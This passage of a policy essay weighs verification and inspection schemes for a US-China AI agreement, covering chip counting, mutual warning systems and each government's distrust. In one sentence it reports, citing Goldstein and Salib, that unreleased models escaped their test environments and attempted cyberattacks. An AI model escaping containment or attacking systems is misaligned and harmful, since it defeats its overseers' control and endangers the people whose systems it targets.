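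Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Broadly, the first relies on people and institutions, the second on technical evidence about the claim itself, and the third on chips and data centres. Combining them makes sense because each needs a different kind of trust. An American inspector may trust a mathematical proof but not a Chinese chip, though the proof would not help the inspector find undeclared chips.

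The verification methods in the paper differ in maturity, and Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, tests, and talks with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. The development process may matter as much as the tools, because each government would suspect a device the other had built alone. The paper shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a list of options, but it does not commit either government to any of them.

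### Would Washington and Beijing accept inspections?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most direct American case against an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies obey. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in models and chips, and slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory".

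Inspectors cannot tell what a model is for by counting chips, but they can count the chips and learn something about how operators use them from power meters and repeated calculations. The claim that inspections and ceilings cannot work for chip-hours therefore goes too far. The difference in legal systems is a stronger objection. An American company that broke the rules would risk lawsuits, leaks and newspaper stories, while a Chinese one might have its government's help. Strong verification is therefore more valuable to the United States than to China, which is a reason to reject an agreement without it.

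Other Americans think the greater danger is to continue at full speed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that efforts to control AI lack time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could create that time together. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, point out that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A company that wants to slow down has a good reason to accept inspectors if its foreign competitors must accept them too.

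*MAD problem*, a press article on the US-Chinese AI rivalry, reports that some people in China worry that American laboratories use safety to control the technology, and that requests for safety data are a trick to get Chinese secrets. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in the article that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically stronger country. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and do not want a deal that keeps China in second place. Statements like the US Treasury secretary's in April, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", do not ease this distrust.

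The Cold War is not a reassuring example for Beijing either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

China also has reasons to accept some verification. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, describes signs that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety, and calls for both governments to move quickly. An agreement could also give China earlier notice of American models that it might otherwise discover only when somebody used them against it. But inspections would have to apply to both sides, and China has avoided mutual inspections in the nuclear field.

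The country in the lead gains less from a mutual warning system. If American laboratories are several months ahead, notice of a Chinese training run would often concern abilities that American models already have, while Beijing would learn from an American notice what is coming. The advance notices that Daley considers would therefore not appeal to a leader that expected its lead to last. Goldstein and Salib think that China will not sign a deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also confirm the fear that safety is a way to hold China back.

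Still, a leader unsure how long its lead will last may want warnings. It could be wrong about a secret project or miss a cheaper way to train models. Daley thinks a warning system is plausible when the cost of an emergency effort to catch up would exceed the benefits of secrecy. A rival's routine notices could also keep a government from panicking over a rumour and starting a dangerous project of its own.

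Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could agree on common warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other. Each would still need enough confidence that the other's brakes worked, which again raises the problem of inspections. Sheehan (2026) suggests a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. If each country improves safety at home for its own reasons, neither has to open its data centres to the other. Such measures are most likely to last when they protect a country even if its rival does nothing, as better security for model weights does. A limit on training is less likely to last this way, because a government that keeps it alone may fall behind.
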